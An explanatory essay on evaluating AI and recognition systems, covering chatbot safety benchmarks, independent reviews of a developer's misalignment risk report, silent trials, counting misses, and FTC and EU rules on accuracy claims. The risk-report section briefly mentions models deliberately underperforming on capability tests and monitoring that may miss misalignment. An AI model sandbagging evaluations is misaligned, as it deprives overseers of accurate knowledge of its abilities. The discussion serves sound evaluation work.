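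Yu and colleagues deal with some of these problems in a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. They took the frequency of each mental health problem from a national survey of young people, asked experts to help weight its severity, and included long conversations as well as single messages. They combined the models' results with estimates of how many teenagers use each service. They estimate that ChatGPT gives replies with too little empathy or understanding in 4.2% of teenagers' conversations about self-injury, or about 100,000 times a month.

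They also estimated the potential harm from conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated below "good" | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Estimated conversations a month | 46,200 | 2,300 |
| Potential-harm score | 15,900 | 1,200 |
| Potential-harm score per conversation | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The total for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times as high because it has more users. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse per conversation, based on figures calculated here from the rounded totals. The totals would help a public health official decide which company to contact first, but a parent choosing between the two models should look at the last row, because the totals rank their safety in the wrong order.

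The estimates are also uncertain. A language model graded the replies, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on only 77% of a sample of 30, so the true share of poor replies could be well above or below 12.5%. The prevalences are real, but the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and had to assume how often teenagers hold such conversations. They present the results as illustrations of possible exposure, which seems right.

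Usage data are least helpful for the rarest harms. If one prompt in ten million comes from someone planning a catastrophe, a sample of a million conversations will probably contain no such prompts.

### A low-risk conclusion that rests on limited ability

Developers do not usually base their case for safety on one clean test. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. One threat it assessed was misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

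Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm is valid. A model that cannot carry out a plan will not do so, whatever its aims and whether or not it can recognize a test of its behaviour. Evidence about ability still comes from tests, which can mislead if the model underperforms on purpose or the testers fail to bring out its best work. But the argument does not depend on inferring the model's aims from its answers to a list of prompts.

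Anthropic deserves credit for making much of this criticism possible. It gave the reviewers its internal report and, though it could veto or redact their review, made no redactions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, says the company had raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological threats. No accuracy test of a classifier would reveal such a gap if the fault lay in where or when the classifier was running.

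Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report. Their criticism is therefore evidence that Anthropic had not ruled out misalignment, but not evidence that its models were misaligned.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the risk that models will speed up AI research. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for this review. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The August commentary adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of models' ability to speed up AI research had saturated, so they could no longer measure how much further a new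 model had advanced.

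## Designing tests and wording claims for deployment

Most buyers of a recognition system see one accuracy figure and have to assume the five premises hold. Developers can design the test to check each premise. Every choice in this table takes money or time, or lowers the reported accuracy, so a developer may reasonably skip some and make a narrower claim.

| Premise | Design choice | Main cost |
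|---|---|---|
| Independence | Keep whole contributors out of training and tuning | Recruiting more people |
| Label coverage | Test with kinds of unknown input that played no part in training or tuning | Collecting them and agreeing on what counts as unknown |
| Label coverage | Fix the operating threshold before the final test | Fresh data are needed after any change |
| Prevalence | Report errors at the rates expected in use | Measuring how often each kind of input occurs |
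| Conditions | Test at a new site without adjusting anything | Access to the site, and a lower score |
| Task | Run the finished version silently beside existing practice | Months of waiting and checking answers |

### A 96% claim, rewritten

Suppose a company makes a phone app for deaf people. The phone vibrates when it picks up one of 20 household sounds, such as a doorbell, a crying baby or a smoke alarm. The company recorded 10,000 clips of these sounds in 40 homes, trained the app on a random nine tenths of them and tested it on the rest. The app labelled 96% correctly, so the company advertises it as "96% accurate". (The app and all its figures are invented.)

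A random split puts the same doorbells and the same echoing hallways in both training and test data. The company therefore starts again and splits the data by home, with 24 homes for training, eight for tuning and eight for testing, and accuracy falls to 88%. If the scores of individual homes have a standard deviation of 7 points, the 95% margin with eight test homes is about 6 points either way. Halving that margin would take about 25 test homes. The company can now write: "Correctly named 88% of clips from eight homes not used in training (plausible range 82% to 94%)."

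A phone also picks up the sounds of vacuum cleaners, televisions and cutlery. The company collects two sets of these sounds, each with different kinds of sound from different homes, and keeps one set for the final test. That set should include difficult cases such as a whistling kettle, which sounds like a smoke alarm. The company also has to decide whether a doorbell on television counts as a doorbell.

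Next, the company uses the tuning homes and the tuning sounds to set a threshold at which 1% of unlisted sounds would trigger an alert. In the final test, the app correctly names 80% of listed sounds, and 2% of unlisted sounds trigger an alert. Adjusting the threshold now would make it an oracle threshold, and the test would no longer be fair. In medical research, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies and found three simulations that had not fixed their thresholds in advance.

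Whether a 2% false-alert rate is tolerable depends on how many unlisted sounds there are. If a home produces 20 listed sounds and 480 unlisted ones a day, the app gives 16 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. If it also misnames one listed sound, about 60% of its alerts are correct. The company could then claim, "In a home with about 500 sounds a day, the app should give 16 correct alerts and 11 wrong ones." The company should report smoke alarms separately, because they are so rare that the app could miss every one without noticeably changing the daily average.

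Medical studies can get prevalence wrong because only some patients receive a definitive diagnosis. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* describes this problem in studies of thyroid nodules. Researchers could usually confirm the diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons had removed, and cancer is more common in those than in the nodules doctors would use AI to assess.

So far, every home has been in one city and every recording has come from one model of phone. The company sends the unchanged app to a housing association elsewhere, whose residents have older phones. The app correctly names 72% of listed sounds there and sends an alert for 3% of other sounds, which means about 14 correct alerts and 14 false ones a day. The company can publish that result or use the recordings to improve the app. If it uses them to improve the app, it needs another new site for the next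 test.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the finished system processes real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its answers. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also calls this "shadow mode" and points out that the data then have the mix of cases, equipment and working habits found in actual use.

Hiding a program's answers also keeps them from influencing its score. Suppose researchers judge a program by whether the patients it flags go on to have surgery. If surgeons can see the flags, they may operate because of them, which would make the program seem right.

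In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) used surgery as the correct answer in this way. Their program analysed ultrasound images of children with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need an operation. In the table, sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the program flagged, and specificity is the share of the others that it cleared.

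| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, image format corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the program flagged every kidney, mainly because the new images were PNG files and the original ones were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC from about 0.5 to 0.85. The new patients were also younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. A closed test on the original images, which were all JPEGs, could not have revealed the format problem.

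Kwong and colleagues had found the correction using the first trial's data, so the 0.85 was no longer a clean test result. They retrained the program on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial. With the threshold set to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, the program caught 97% but also flagged 46% of the others. About 11% of the scans in that trial showed an obstructed kidney, so only about one flag in five was correct. The 75 scans of obstructed kidneys came from just 28 children, so the 97% is less certain than it looks.

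Silent trials are easiest when the right answer becomes known for every case. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent deployment that predicted the length of 1,052 hospital stays. The researchers could score every prediction once the patient went home. Many other silent trials have weaker evidence. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Far more of them reported measures such as AUROC than reported checking the system's output against the true clinical answer. There are no formal guidelines for running silent trials.

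The company with the sound app could run a silent trial in 30 homes for four weeks. The app would record its alerts without showing them, while residents continued to rely on their flashing doorbells. The company might then claim: "In 30 homes that supplied no training data, version 2.1 correctly named 70% of listed sounds (plausible range 65% to 75%) and gave about 12 false alerts a day." Although less attractive in an advertisement than "96% accurate", this claim would help a buyer decide whether to keep the flashing doorbell.

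After a week of false alerts, people may start to ignore the phone. A silent trial can't reveal how they will respond, so measuring that takes a trial with the alerts switched on. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomized trials of this kind are expensive and recommends silent trials as an earlier step.

### Counting the misses

To calculate the 70%, the company has to know how many sounds the app missed. Live records rarely contain this information, because people check alerts but have no reason to check periods without alerts.

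The UK Home Office's public record of face recognition at the port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), has columns for faces seen, total alerts and incorrect alerts, but none for people on the watchlist who walked past undetected. For two sessions in February 2026, it appears to list an intervention and an arrest but no alert. If either person was on the watchlist, the system missed someone, but the published figures don't show whether either was.

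One remedy is to check some of the cases the system cleared. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example of a cancer scan.

| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsies that found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied most of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. If the patients who weren't biopsied resemble those with the same scan result who were, there are about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The sensitivity would then be 67 out of 117, or 57%.

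The corrected figure depends heavily on the five cancers found after normal scans. It would be 77% if biopsies had found two such cancers and 45% if they had found eight. Researchers can also find missed cancers by checking for later diagnoses, but only seven of the 13 breast-screening studies linked women with clear results to a cancer registry.

Checking a sample of people who triggered no alert is a poor way to measure misses when targets are very rare. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on a watchlist, police could identify 1,000 of these people and would probably not find a single miss. Police can instead add volunteers to the watchlist, record when each one walks past, and count a miss whenever the system gives no alert.

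The National Physical Laboratory used seeding in its London tests. The volunteers wore barcoded badges, which staff scanned to log each walk past the cameras. Airports do something similar with baggage scanners. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes software that inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether staff spot them.

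Seeding would also help to interpret police records. Suppose that 100 volunteers had each walked past the Western Australian cameras once and 89 had triggered alerts. The true hit rate would probably lie between 81% and 94%. If $C$ is the number of correct alerts and $h$ is the hit rate, the expected number of misses is

$$C\left(\frac{1}{h}-1\right)$$

With the 283 alerts that police did not record as wrong, this gives about 19 to 65 misses. The range from the published totals alone is far wider.

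This estimate assumes that wanted people are as easy to recognize as volunteers, which they probably aren't. The London volunteers had posed for new, well-lit photographs, and staff retook any that didn't meet the police standard. The photograph of a wanted person may be old or poor. The laboratory also collected all its video on bright, sunny days. A good test would include some volunteers whose only photograph is ten years old, and would have some volunteers walk past in the rain.

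The sound company can seed its trial cheaply by ringing doorbells and pressing the test buttons on smoke alarms at recorded times.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence that would support each claim, assuming every result comes with a margin of error that accounts for clustering.

| Wording of the claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| "Ranks above system B on dataset D" | Both systems run on the same test items, which neither saw in training |
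| "Labels 96% of the test items in D correctly" | One run on those items, with a description of how they were separated from the training data |
| "Labels 88% correctly for new people like those in D" | A test on contributors who played no part in training or tuning |
| "Labels 80% of known inputs correctly and accepts 2% of unknown ones" | The same, plus new kinds of unknown input and a threshold fixed in advance |
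| "About 60% of alerts will be right" | The same, plus a measurement of how often each kind of input occurs in the intended use |
| "Also works at sites other than ours" | Tests at several new sites, without any adjustment |
| "Will be right this often for new users here" | A silent trial or seeded live test of the current version, at that place, that counts misses as well as false alerts |
| "Makes users better off" | A comparison of people with and without the system, preferably randomized |

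Evidence that supports the claim in a later row does not always support the claims in earlier rows. For example, a silent trial at one hospital can support a claim about that hospital without showing that the system would work at other hospitals or that it is better than a competing system.

Current standards already call for some of this detail. The National Physical Laboratory followed two parts of the ISO/IEC biometric standard in its 2026 test. It states the watchlist size and threshold with each rate, so a police force using a different threshold can see that the published hit rate does not apply to it.

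In medicine, reviewers can use the QUADAS-AI checklist to judge the risk of bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy. It covers how researchers selected patients, ran the AI and established the correct diagnosis, and whether they followed every patient to an outcome. Reviewers of the breast-screening studies used it to identify missing registry links and thresholds not fixed in advance. Kwong and colleagues note that reporting guidelines exist for developing clinical AI and for testing it in live care, but the silent phase between them has had much less attention.

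Published evidence for products already on sale is often inadequate. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed study of whether they worked, and another eight had only one. Of the 131 studies the reviewers found, 38% were independent of the manufacturer. Only 27% reported which version of the model they had tested, so buyers often can't tell whether a result applies to the version on sale.

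### Accuracy claims in law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that advertise accuracy without adequate evidence, such as Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's tool used a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and put online. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the advertised 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado had not tested the model on the marketing copy and other plain writing that its customers submitted. The students had also published results for other kinds of text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it detected only 53.2% of AI-written text.

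When it announced the case in April 2025, the FTC compared the advertised 98% with an "accuracy rate" of 53% on general text, and an official said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% understates the tool's accuracy because it leaves out results on human writing. The comparable figures are 98.3% and 74.5%. If half the passages were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the tool correctly identified about 96% of human-written passages, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The advertised accuracy was still more than 20 points too high for the writing that customers submitted.

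The FTC issued its final order on 21 August 2025. Workado may now make claims about how well its detectors work only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines this as tests or other expert evidence gathered objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Workado must keep its test data, along with records of the mix of classes, the steps it took to avoid overlap with the training data, and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use. Those records cover much of what the independence, prevalence and conditions premises require.

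The company must also email its subscribers about the settlement and file compliance reports one year after the order and annually for three more years. The order lasts for at least 20 years. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid nothing under the settlement, but each future violation could cost up to $53,088, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, saying the order already required sufficient evidence.

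In an earlier case, IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in home security systems, claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces, that its accuracy was among the highest on the market and that it had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 different people and that IntelliVision had generated variants of those images. With ten variants per person, the software would have trained on a million images but still only 100,000 faces.

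A ranking on stored data was enough to challenge IntelliVision's claim about accuracy. The FTC pointed out that the algorithm IntelliVision submitted to NIST was not among the 100 best that NIST had tested by December 2023, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The claim about bias needed separate results for different groups of people, and the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked the evidence to support it. Under the final order, the company must have competent and reliable testing before making claims about accuracy, bias or the detection of fake faces.

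The FTC acted after the advertisements had appeared, whereas the EU's AI Act will require companies to declare accuracy in advance. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it.

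These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

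Article 15 does not specify which kind of test the declared accuracy must come from. It leaves the methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. An explanatory passage in the Act urges providers to avoid misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*), but much will depend on whether the coming standards accept an accuracy figure from a random split.

### Cost, repeatability and the unknown

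Open tests are expensive. The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reports that six days of face recognition at Holyhead cost £50,000. The Home Office record shows two alerts for those days, or £25,000 per alert. Few makers of bird-song apps could justify spending that much, and they don't need to if they publish a closed-set score and describe it accurately. A company that wants people to rely on its app to detect a smoke alarm has a much better reason to pay for open testing.

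Live tests are also hard to repeat, since the same crowd never walks past twice. Recording the test solves much of this problem. Testers collected the London video in 2022 to evaluate software from another company, NEC, so the National Physical Laboratory could test Corsight's software on the same crowd four years later. But recordings go out of date, and they can't show how officers would respond to the new software's alerts.

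No test can include every kind of unknown input, but a trial in real conditions can estimate how many inputs belong to kinds it has not yet encountered. Suppose the phones in the silent trial record 1,000 unlisted sounds, and 30 of these are of kinds that occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, $N_1$, by the total number of observations, $N$:

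$$P(\text{next sound is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{30}{1000} = 3\%$$

The estimate holds only if future sounds come from the same mix as the recorded ones, and it doesn't predict whether the app will reject new kinds of sound. The mix can change after the launch, for example when a family buys a parrot, so the company has to keep checking.

The strongest objection is that closed tests remain the cheapest way to compare methods. Running two systems on the same items removes much of the chance variation, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the first system gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. With $n$ independent items, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

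$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two systems are tested on the same 1,000 items. The first gets 900 right and the second gets 880, with $b=40$ items that only the first got right and $c=20$ that only the second got right. The difference is 2 points with a 95% margin of about 1.5 points, so the first system is probably better. If each system had been tested on its own 1,000 items, the margin would be about 2.7 points and the result would be inconclusive. Two live trials in different weeks would also have this wider margin, because they would use different items, and the crowds and weather would differ too.

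Buyers can therefore use stored data to choose a few candidates and run the expensive tests only on those. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police did much the same. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, they already knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm performed well, and they worked with the National Physical Laboratory to find out how well it performed in police use.
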